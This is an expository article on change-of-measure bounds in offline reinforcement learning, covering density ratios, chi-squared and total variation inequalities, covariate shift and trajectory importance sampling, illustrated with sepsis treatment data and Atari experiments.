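# Change-of-Measure Bounds in Reinforcement Learning: From Error on the Sampling Distribution to Error on the States and Actions a Policy Visits

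## Policies, visited states and where the error is measured

Reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible over time. Most of its methods learn a function from data, such as a prediction of the total future reward after a given action, and then use that function to choose actions. The data come from an earlier way of acting, so a test on those data measures the function's error in the situations that the earlier way of acting produced. A new way of acting leads to other situations. A change-of-measure bound is an inequality that limits the average error in the new situations to at most the average error in the old ones times a factor built from the density ratio, which is a situation's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Much of the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where the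 learner has a fixed dataset and cannot run new experiments, relies on such bounds.

### A treatment rule learned from hospital records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, a doctor had decided how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. The researchers sorted the doses of each into five levels, giving 25 possible treatments, and set a positive reward for survival and a negative one for death. A standard algorithm learned a treatment policy from the records. The policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

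The recommendation makes little clinical sense, but its origin is easy to trace. Most of the very sick patients had received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway. The records therefore held plenty of evidence on how aggressive treatment turns out for such patients and next to none on leaving them untreated. The predicted outcome of no treatment was close to a guess, and the guess came out above the well-documented bad results. Averaged over the records, this mistake costs almost nothing, because a very sick and untreated patient hardly ever appears there. Under the learned policy it happens with every very sick patient. (Rarity may not be the only trouble in data of this kind. Gottesman and colleagues also warn that sicker patients both receive more treatment and die more often, so that treatment looks harmful unless the recorded variables capture how sick each patient was.)

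The shift can also be milder. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for starting a second-line drug, vasopressin, and studied it on 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a summary in UMEM Educational Pearls, the rule started the drug in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. The records contain many examples of starting vasopressin, and the rule may well be right, but prediction errors for that action now carry nearly three times the weight they had in the data. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) add in *ABC'S of AI* that the model learned only from past decisions, with no record of what other decisions would have led to, and that no trial on new patients has been reported.

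Hospital data leave several explanations open, so a controlled experiment is useful. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of neural networks on Atari games. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture and learned from the same batches in the same order, but only the "active" one chose the moves that generated the data. The two gave similar values to the moves the active network typically made but agreed less on other moves. After 100 million steps, their preferred moves differed in more than 75% of states on average over 57 games. When the passive network played for itself, it generally did much worse than the active one.

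In a harsher variant, the passive network started as a copy of a trained active one and kept learning from games played by the frozen original. Its play still decayed quickly in all but the easiest games. More random play during data collection narrowed the gap between the two networks, as expected if rarely tried moves cause it. This problem is usually called extrapolation error. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) attributes part of it to the training loss, which weights each state and action by its frequency in the data rather than under the current policy.

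### Markov decision processes and occupancies

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition law $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a distribution for the first state. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state. The target policy is the one whose performance we want to know, and it usually differs from the policy that produced the data.

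Two versions of the model are common, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out both in full. In the discounted version the process never ends, and a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, for a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The return of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

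The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the finite-horizon version, each episode lasts exactly $H$ steps without discounting, and the policy, rewards and transition law may change from step to step. The formulas below use the discounted version except where $H$ appears. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no return can exceed $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or $H R_{\max}$ in the finite-horizon version.

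The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward under $\pi$. The Q function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterward. Many methods estimate the Q function because a learner who knows it for a given policy can improve on that policy by picking the action with the highest Q value in each state.

Now for the object that records where a policy goes. In the finite-horizon version the occupancy at step $h$ is simply the probability of being at a given pair at that step, $d^\pi_h(s,a) = \Pr_\pi[s_h = s, a_h = a]$. In the discounted version the occupancy pools all steps, with less weight on later ones:

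$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \,\Pr{}_\pi[s_t = s,\, a_t = a].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one, so $d^\pi$ is a probability distribution. Swapping the sum and the expectation in the definition of the return gives $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)]$. A policy's return is its average reward over its occupancy, scaled by the effective horizon. Two policies therefore differ in return only if their occupancies differ.

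Let $\mu$ denote the sampling distribution of the pairs $(s,a)$ in the dataset. Each pair comes with its reward and a next state drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. In practice $\mu$ is often the occupancy of whoever chose the actions, such as the doctors in the sepsis example. Successive records of one patient are not independent, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treat the $n$ records as independent draws, which they describe as a standard simplification. The rewards and the transition law are the same in the data and in later use, and only the frequency of each pair changes.

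### The Bellman operator and the Bellman error

A Q function satisfies a consistency condition: the value of a pair equals the reward there plus the discounted value of the pair that comes next. For any candidate function $f$, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ computes the right-hand side of that condition,

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s',\,a'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,f(s',a'),$$

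and $Q^\pi$ is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged. The Bellman error of $f$ at a pair is the difference $f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)$. It is zero everywhere exactly when $f = Q^\pi$.

A second operator, $\mathcal{T}$, replaces the average over the policy's next action with the maximum over all next actions, and its fixed point is the Q function of the best possible policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, on a fixed dataset, the maximum can select an action that nobody ever took in state $s'$. If $f$ overestimates that action, the overestimate enters the training target for the pair before it, and then for the pair before that. The Atari experiments suggest that this feedback worsens the passive network's failure but is not the root cause. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive network the active network's targets, it no longer overestimated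 values, but it still failed to learn in all but the easiest games.

### What a least-squares fit guarantees

Fitting a value or reward function to data is a regression problem. The input is the pair $(s,a)$, the output is a noisy number $y$, and the target is the conditional mean $f^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a]$. The learner fixes a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions, such as all linear functions of some features or a neural network with any setting of its weights, and picks the member $\hat f$ with the smallest average squared difference from the observed outputs.

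Suppose first that $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, a condition called realizability. For any $f$, write $f - y$ as $(f - f^*) + (f^* - y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $f^* - y$ has mean zero at every input. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-y)^2] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[(f^*-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-f^*)^2].$$

So a function that predicts the outputs nearly as well as possible must also lie close to $f^*$, on average over $\mu$. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use this identity and show that for a finite class the expected error falls like $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$. The usual form of the result holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

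$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}^2\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a numerical constant and outputs lie between 0 and $V_{\max}$. For a general bounded loss the rate is only the square root of $\log|\mathcal{F}|/n$; the faster rate comes from the curvature of the square. The number of states does not appear at all, which is what makes the result attractive for large problems. Infinite classes need some other measure of size in place of $|\mathcal{F}|$, but the shape of the bound is much the same.

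The average on the left is over $\mu$, and the guarantee covers only that distribution. For example, with a million candidate functions, $\delta = 0.01$, $n = 100{,}000$ and a hidden constant of one, the right-hand side is about $0.00018\,V_{\max}^2$. A function satisfies this bound if it is wrong by the full $V_{\max}$ on a set of pairs with total probability 0.00018 and exactly right elsewhere. About 18 of the 100,000 records would fall in that set. Under a policy that spends half its time there, the function's mean squared error is $0.5\,V_{\max}^2$, nearly three thousand times the bound. If $\mu$ gives the set no probability at all, the function can take any values there, and more data from $\mu$ will not correct them.

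The same kind of guarantee is available for the Bellman error, but the natural training loss is a biased estimate of that error. The loss compares $f(s,a)$ with the one-step target $r + \gamma f(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the recorded next state and $a'$ follows $\pi$. Its average equals the mean squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and because that variance depends on $f$, minimizing the loss can select the wrong function. One remedy is to fit a second function to the same targets and subtract its loss as an estimate of the variance. This works only if the second function's class contains the true update $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. Fitted Q iteration, which runs a sequence of regressions with each round's targets built from the previous round's fit, has the same requirement.

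The class must therefore satisfy a second condition, Bellman completeness, which holds when $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Realizability for values requires only that $\mathcal{F}$ contain $Q^\pi$. (When the learner seeks the best policy, $\mathcal{T}$ and its fixed point replace $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$.) *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) attributes the difference to the targets, which supervised learning observes directly but the learner here builds from its own estimates, whose errors compound. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) points out a practical difference as well: adding functions to a class never destroys realizability but can destroy completeness, because the class must also contain the update of each new function. We discuss later what happens when either condition fails. When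 both hold, Jiang and Xie obtain a mean squared Bellman error under $\mu$ of the same order as in the regression bound above.

### Weighted norms and the worst-case norm

It helps to have notation that shows which distribution an average refers to. For a function $g$ of state-action pairs, a distribution $\nu$ and a number $p \ge 1$, the weighted $p$-norm is

$$\|g\|_{p,\nu} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\,|g(s,a)|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

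The regression guarantee bounds $\|\hat f - f^*\|_{2,\mu}$. The worst-case norm $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest value of $|g(s,a)|$ over all state-action pairs, whatever their probability. In the numerical example, $\|\hat f - f^*\|_{2,\mu}$ is about $0.013\,V_{\max}$ and $\|\hat f - f^*\|_\infty$ is $V_{\max}$.

Classical dynamic programming, the theory of computing values when the transition law is known, works in the worst-case norm. Its central fact is that the Bellman operator is a contraction. At any pair, $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ and $\mathcal{T}^\pi g$ differ by $\gamma$ times the average difference of $f$ and $g$ at the next pair, and an average cannot exceed a maximum, so

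$$\|\mathcal{T}^\pi f - \mathcal{T}^\pi g\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|f-g\|_\infty .$$

A bound on the value error follows in two lines. Write $f - Q^\pi = (f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f) + (\mathcal{T}^\pi f - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi)$, which is allowed because $Q^\pi = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi$. The second bracket is at most $\gamma\|f - Q^\pi\|_\infty$, and rearranging gives

$$\|f - Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{\|f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

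This holds for every policy and does not involve $\mu$, but it requires the Bellman error to be small at every pair. With a small table of states and a simulator that can start from any of them, a learner can sample each pair often enough to achieve that. When patients are described by 47 measurements, there are far too many pairs to sample this way. Jiang and Xie also stress that least squares controls only the much weaker norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,\mu}$.

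One might hope to repeat the contraction argument in the weighted norm. The first step goes through, since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, but the distribution changes along the way:

$$\|\mathcal{T}^\pi f - \mathcal{T}^\pi g\|_{2,\mu} \le \gamma\,\|f-g\|_{2,\mu'}, \qquad \mu'(s',a') = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s').$$

Here $\mu'$ is the distribution of the next state-action pair when the first pair is drawn from $\mu$ and the next action from $\pi$. If $\pi$ leaves $\mu$ unchanged, then $\mu' = \mu$ and the contraction still holds. Otherwise, each application of the operator means measuring the error one step further along the trajectories that $\pi$ follows from the data, and the argument needs an inequality that bounds an average under $\mu'$ by an average under $\mu$.

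## The density ratio and the inequalities it gives

Let $x=(s,a)$ be a state-action pair, $\mu$ the sampling distribution, and $\nu$ any other distribution over the same pairs. In applications, $\nu$ is usually the occupancy $d^\pi$ of a target policy or the next-pair distribution $\mu'$ that made the contraction argument fail. Let $g(x)$ be the error of a fitted function at $x$.

### The ratio on a discrete space

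With finitely or countably many pairs, the density ratio is the quotient $w(x) = \nu(x)/\mu(x)$. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(x)$ inside a sum gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] = \sum_x \nu(x)\,g(x) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,g(x) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g].$$

This step is exact, but it requires $\mu(x) > 0$ wherever $\nu(x) > 0$. Setting $g = 1$ shows that the ratio averages to one over the data, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w] = 1$, so it can be large at some pairs only if it is below one at others.

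Here is a made-up example with three pairs:

$$\mu = (0.90,\ 0.09,\ 0.01), \qquad \nu = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2).$$

The third pair could represent very sick, untreated patients, who make up 1% of the records but 20% of the cases under a learned treatment policy. The density ratios for the three pairs are about 0.56, 3.33 and 20.

### Absolute continuity and the Radon-Nikodym derivative

On a continuous space a single point usually has probability zero under both distributions, and the quotient of probabilities is 0/0. The general definition therefore works with sets. The distribution $\nu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu$ if every set $A$ with $\mu(A) = 0$ also has $\nu(A) = 0$. The Radon-Nikodym theorem then provides a nonnegative function $w$ such that

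$$\nu(A) = \int_A w\,d\mu \quad\text{for every measurable set } A.$$

This function is the Radon-Nikodym derivative $d\nu/d\mu$, and it is unique up to a set of $\mu$-probability zero. On a discrete space, $w$ is the ratio defined earlier, and if both distributions have density functions, it is the ratio of the densities. The identity $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[wg]$ still holds. The definition of $w$ is this identity for functions $g$ equal to 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and the identity extends to other $g$ through weighted sums and limits of such functions. The "largest" ratio now means the smallest number that $w$ exceeds only with $\mu$-probability zero.

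Absolute continuity is not symmetric, as stated in the lecture notes *Differentiation*. If doctors sometimes gave drug A and sometimes drug B, a policy that always gives A is absolutely continuous with respect to their records. But a policy that mixes the two drugs is not absolutely continuous with respect to records from doctors who always gave A.

Continuous actions make the condition easy to violate. Suppose the doses in the records follow a bell curve and the target policy always gives exactly 5 units. The event "the dose is exactly 5" has probability zero under $\mu$ and one under $\nu$, so no density ratio exists, even though the records may contain many doses between 4.9 and 5.1. A smooth regression function fitted to those nearby records could still estimate the outcome at 5, but the density ratio doesn't account for how close two state-action pairs are.

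### Places the data never reach

When absolute continuity fails, the Lebesgue decomposition splits $\nu$ uniquely into two parts, $\nu = \nu_a + \nu_s$. The part $\nu_a$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mu$ and has a derivative $w$. The singular part $\nu_s$ sits entirely on a set that has $\mu$-probability zero. For an error between 0 and $B$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g] + \int g\,d\nu_s \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g] + B\,\nu_s(\mathcal{X}),$$

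where $\nu_s(\mathcal{X})$ is the total probability that the target puts outside the data's reach.

If the example instead has $\mu = (0.90, 0.10, 0)$, the ratios at the first two pairs are 0.56 and 3, and they average to 0.8 under $\mu$ instead of 1. The missing 0.2 is the singular part, which is all on the third pair. A fitted function can be correct on the first two pairs, and so have zero error under $\mu$, but still have an average error of $0.2B$ under $\nu$. Only an assumption about the function, such as smoothness or linearity, can reduce that term. Jiang and Xie use the convention that 0/0 is zero and that a positive number divided by zero is infinity. Under this convention, the inequalities below remain formally true when there is a singular part, but the multiplicative ones have an infinite factor.

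### The largest ratio

Go back to the original $\mu$, with 0.01 on the third pair, and let $w_{\max}$ be the largest ratio. Applying the identity to the squared error and replacing $w$ by its largest value gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,g^2] \;\le\; w_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2].$$

The mean squared error grows by at most a factor of $w_{\max}$, and its square root by at most a factor of $\sqrt{w_{\max}}$. The same argument works for any power $p \ge 1$ of the absolute error, and Jiang and Xie present it in this general form.

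Equality holds exactly when the error is zero wherever the ratio is below its maximum, except on a set of $\mu$-probability zero. No smaller constant works for every error function. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, if $g = 1$ where $w$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $w_{\max}$ and $g = 0$ elsewhere, the expected error grows by a factor within $\varepsilon$ of $w_{\max}$.

In the example, $w_{\max} = 20$. Suppose one fitted function is off by 0.1 at every pair, and a second is off by 1 at the third pair and exact at the first two. Both have mean squared error 0.01 under $\mu$, so measuring squared error on data from $\mu$ cannot distinguish them. Under $\nu$, the mean squared error is still 0.01 for the first function but 0.2 for the second. The bound gives 0.2 for both, which is exact for the second function and 20 times too large for the first.

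In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) base a lower bound on the same contrast. They compare two predictors that are equally good on the training distribution. One has errors that are spread out, while the other's errors all lie where the test distribution puts more weight than the training distribution does.

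Errors in ordinary regression tend to concentrate where data are scarce, as in the bad case, but in this example they do so only partly. Suppose the learner averages the outputs separately at each pair. With $n$ records and noise variance $\sigma^2$, about $n\mu(x)$ records fall on pair $x$, so the expected squared error there is about $\sigma^2/(n\mu(x))$. Averaged over $\mu$, this error is $3\sigma^2/n$, because each of the three pairs contributes $\sigma^2/n$. Averaged over $\nu$, it is $(\sigma^2/n)\sum_x w(x)$, or about $23.9\,\sigma^2/n$, which is about 8 times as large.

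### The second moment and the chi-squared divergence

A single pair with an extreme ratio determines $w_{\max}$, however rarely $\nu$ visits it. A less sensitive measure of shift is the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\nu\|\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] - 1,$$

where the second equality uses $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w] = 1$. It is the variance of the ratio under the sampling distribution. In the example $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = 0.25/0.9 + 0.09/0.09 + 0.04/0.01 \approx 5.28$, so the divergence is 4.28.

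To get a bound from it, write $\|w\|$ and $\|g\|$ for the square roots of $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]$ and expand a square that cannot be negative:

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{w}{\|w\|} - \frac{|g|}{\|g\|}\Big)^2\Big] = 2 - \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[w|g|]}{\|w\|\,\|g\|}.$$

Rearranging gives the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and with the identity $\mathbb{E}_\nu|g| = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w|g|]$ it becomes

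$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|g| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\nu\|\mu)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]}.$$

In the example, the mean absolute error under $\nu$ is at most 2.30 times the root mean squared error under $\mu$. Both fitted functions have a root mean squared error of 0.1 under $\mu$, so the bound is 0.23. Their actual mean absolute errors under $\nu$ are 0.1 for the uniform error and 0.2 for the concentrated one. Equality requires $|g|$ to be proportional to $w$. Errors of about 0.024, 0.145 and 0.871 at the three pairs meet this condition, with a root mean squared error of 0.1 under $\mu$ and a mean of 0.23 under $\nu$.

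The second moment never exceeds the maximum. Put $g = w$ in the identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[w\cdot w] = \mathbb{E}_\nu[w] \le w_{\max}.$$

Equality holds only if $w = w_{\max}$ at every pair that $\nu$ visits, in which case $\nu$ is $\mu$ restricted to some set and rescaled. Otherwise the chi-squared bound on the mean absolute error is strictly better. In the example it gives 0.23, while combining the largest-ratio bound with the fact that a mean absolute error is at most the root mean squared error gives $\sqrt{20}\times 0.1 \approx 0.45$.

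The second moment can also be finite when the maximum is infinite. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 1.5. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, so the largest-ratio bound is useless, but the second moment is only 1.15. For a general target variance $\sigma^2$, the second moment is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2-\sigma^2})$ when $\sigma^2 < 2$ and infinite otherwise. If the target instead has variance 1 and its mean is shifted by $m$, the second moment is $e^{m^2}$, which is 2.7 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 8,100 for a shift of three.

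Using the weaker measure, $\chi^2$, instead of the largest ratio gives a slower rate for the mean squared error. Cauchy-Schwarz bounds the mean absolute error under $\nu$, but many arguments need the mean squared error. Applying it to $g^2$ instead of $g$ gives a bound that involves the fourth power of the error, and if $|g| \le B$ this simplifies to $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g^2] \le B\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]}$. When the mean squared error on the data falls like $1/n$, this bound falls only like $1/\sqrt n$, whereas the largest-ratio bound falls like $1/n$.

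Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, collect many inequalities of this type. One of them interpolates between the two measures. For any $\alpha > 1$, and with $\beta = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu|g| \le \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,\|g\|_{\beta,\mu}.$$

At $\alpha = 2$ this is the chi-squared bound. As $\alpha$ grows, the first factor approaches $w_{\max}$ and the second approaches the mean absolute error on the data. With $\alpha = 3$, the bound is 0.203 for the concentrated error, very near the true 0.2, but 0.44 for the uniform error. The usual choice is $\alpha = 2$ because least squares controls the 2-norm.

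It may seem odd that the chi-squared bound is loose for a constant error, whose average is the same under every distribution. Subtracting averages repairs this. Since $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)(g - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g])]$, the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[g]\big| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\nu\|\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}_\mu(g)},$$

known as the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins inequality. A constant error has no variance, so the bound is exact for it. More generally, equality holds when $g$ is a linear function of $w$. The divergence is therefore the largest value that the squared difference in means, divided by the variance under $\mu$, can take over all functions, a characterization that *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses. (The same work bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\log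 w]$, by $\log(1+\chi^2)$.)

The refinement does not improve the bound if we have only a regression guarantee, because that guarantee limits only $\mathbb{E}_\mu[g^2]$, the squared mean plus the variance. If this sum is $\varepsilon^2$ and we don't know how it divides between the two terms, the worst case is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, which is the original bound.

### Total variation and the additive bound

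The third inequality adds a term instead of multiplying. The total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\mu) = \tfrac12\sum_x|\nu(x)-\mu(x)| = \sum_{x:\,\nu(x)>\mu(x)}\big(\nu(x)-\mu(x)\big).$$

The two sums agree because both distributions add up to one, so the total excess of $\nu$ over $\mu$ equals its total shortfall. In the example, the excess is $0.21 + 0.19 = 0.4$.

Suppose $g$ takes values between $a$ and $a+R$. Subtracting $a$ from $g$ does not change the difference of its two averages, and dropping the negative terms can only increase it:

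$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] = \sum_x(\nu(x)-\mu(x))(g(x)-a) \le \sum_{x:\,\nu(x)>\mu(x)}(\nu(x)-\mu(x))\,R = R\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\mu).$$

Hence $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] \le \mathbb{E}_\mu[g] + R\,\mathrm{TV}(\nu,\mu)$. Equality holds when $g$ is at the top of its range wherever $w > 1$ and at the bottom wherever $w < 1$. On a general space, the Hahn decomposition theorem gives the set on which $\nu$ exceeds $\mu$, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

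The additive bound does not need absolute continuity. The total variation distance is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions put all their mass on disjoint sets. For the normal distributions with variances 1 and 2, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, but the total variation distance is about 0.17. The drawback is that the added term does not shrink as the fit improves. With unlimited data, the error under $\mu$ may go to zero, and the two multiplicative bounds then also go to zero if their factors are finite, but the additive bound in the example does not fall below $0.4R$. The additive bound is most useful when the two policies are close, as in policy-gradient methods that limit the size of each update.

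The table gives the bounds for both fitted functions when the learner knows only that errors lie between 0 and 1, so $R = 1$.

| | Error 0.1 everywhere | Error 1 on the third pair only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error under $\mu$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean squared error under $\nu$ | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Largest-ratio bound on the squared error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Additive bound on the squared error | 0.41 | 0.41 |
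| Mean absolute error under $\mu$ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Mean absolute error under $\nu$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared bound on the absolute error | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Additive bound on the absolute error | 0.50 | 0.41 |

If a learner knew that the first error was constant, it could set $R = 0$, and the additive bound would be exact.

### The worst placement of an error

The largest-ratio and additive bounds are the two ends of one family. For an error measure $g$ between 0 and $B$, such as a squared error, and any threshold $\tau \ge 0$, subtract $\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]$ from $\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]$, drop the negative terms and replace $g$ by $B$ in the rest:

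$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[g] \le \tau\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g] + B\sum_x\max\{\nu(x)-\tau\mu(x),\,0\}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the sum is the total variation distance. At $\tau = w_{\max}$ the sum vanishes and only the multiplicative term remains.

An intermediate threshold can give a tighter bound than either extreme. Suppose the mean squared error under $\mu$ is 0.05 and no squared error exceeds 1. The largest-ratio bound gives 1, which adds nothing to that assumption, and the additive bound gives 0.45. Setting $\tau$ to 3.33, the ratio at the second pair, gives 0.33. This bound is attained when the squared error is 1 on the third pair, which contributes 0.01 to the mean under $\mu$, and 0.44 on the second pair, which contributes the remaining 0.04. The average under $\nu$ is then $0.2 + 0.3\times 0.44 \approx 0.33$.

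In general, the error under $\nu$ is largest when errors fill the pairs in order of their ratio, highest first, until the error allowed under $\mu$ runs out. With an allowance of 0.01 or less, all the error fits on the third pair, and the largest-ratio bound is exact. With an allowance of 0.10, the error covers exactly the pairs where $w > 1$, and the additive bound is exact.

So the density ratio gives the growth in average error for the worst placement of that error. It doesn't depend on where a particular fitted function is wrong. Even when the ratio is 20, the error may stay the same or shrink. If it lies entirely on the first pair, for example, the mean squared error under $\nu$ is 0.56 times that under $\mu$. Improving on the worst case requires knowing something about the possible errors, for instance that they are linear in a few features.

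### The same problem in statistics

Statisticians call this problem covariate shift. A learner predicts $y$ from $x$, and the distribution of $x$ changes between training and use while the conditional mean of $y$ given $x$ stays the same. In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) give the example of medical images from hospitals with different equipment and patients, and credit Shimodaira with the first statistical study of the problem.

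Their results indicate that the factor $w_{\max}$ comes from the problem itself rather than from crude analysis. They show that ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on complicated functions, achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors when the ratio is bounded. Running it requires only an upper bound on the ratio. For a linear model with $D$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, its squared error under the target distribution is of order $w_{\max}\sigma^2 D/n$, up to a logarithm. As Amortila and colleagues put it, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of $w_{\max}$. In the worst case, 100,000 records with $w_{\max} = 20$ are about as useful as 5,000 records from the target distribution, and no method avoids this loss without further assumptions.

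A learner that knows the ratio can also weight each record by $w(x)$ during training. By the identity, the weighted loss has the same average as the loss under $\nu$. In the example, a record of the third pair then counts 20 times and a record of the first pair 0.56 times, so a few noisy records can dominate the fit. Ma and colleagues cap the weights to limit this variance. Their capped estimator needs only $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]$ to be finite, and for a linear model its squared error is of order $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]\,D/n$, up to logarithms. This rate is better than the $1/\sqrt n$ from Cauchy-Schwarz above because weighting changes which function the learner picks, whereas Cauchy-Schwarz took the fitted function as given.

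The ratio is usually unknown in practice, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that weighting with an estimated ratio can be fragile even when the shift looks minor. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proposes a method for handling large ratios. It first estimates the ratio of the target to a mixture of target and source, a ratio that cannot exceed the inverse of the target's share in the mixture. It then truncates the estimate and converts it to the ordinary ratio. The resulting regression has near-optimal error rates over a range of smoothness levels, provided the unlabeled sample used to estimate the ratio grows fast enough relative to the labeled sample.

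A hospital that wants to use a diagnostic model can collect its own unlabeled images. An offline reinforcement learner has no comparable sample from $d^\pi$, because the only direct way to see which states a policy visits is to run it.

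## Ratios over whole trajectories and over single steps

An offline learner cannot sample from $d^\pi$, but if it knows the data-collecting policy's action probabilities, it can compute exactly the ratio of the probabilities of an entire trajectory, $\tau = (s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$, under $\pi$ and under the data-collecting policy. This ratio is easy to confuse with the ratio of occupancies at a single state-action pair, which can be smaller by a factor exponential in the horizon.

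### Importance sampling over trajectories

Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that produced the data, often called the logging policy, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of the first state. In the finite-horizon version, a policy $\pi$ produces $\tau$ with probability

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

Divide this by the same expression for $\pi_D$. The unknown factors $\rho$ and $P$ appear in both and cancel, which leaves

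$$w(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_D(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, the change-of-measure identity gives $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[w(\tau)R(\tau)]$. The importance sampling estimator replaces this expectation with an average over the $n$ recorded trajectories:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

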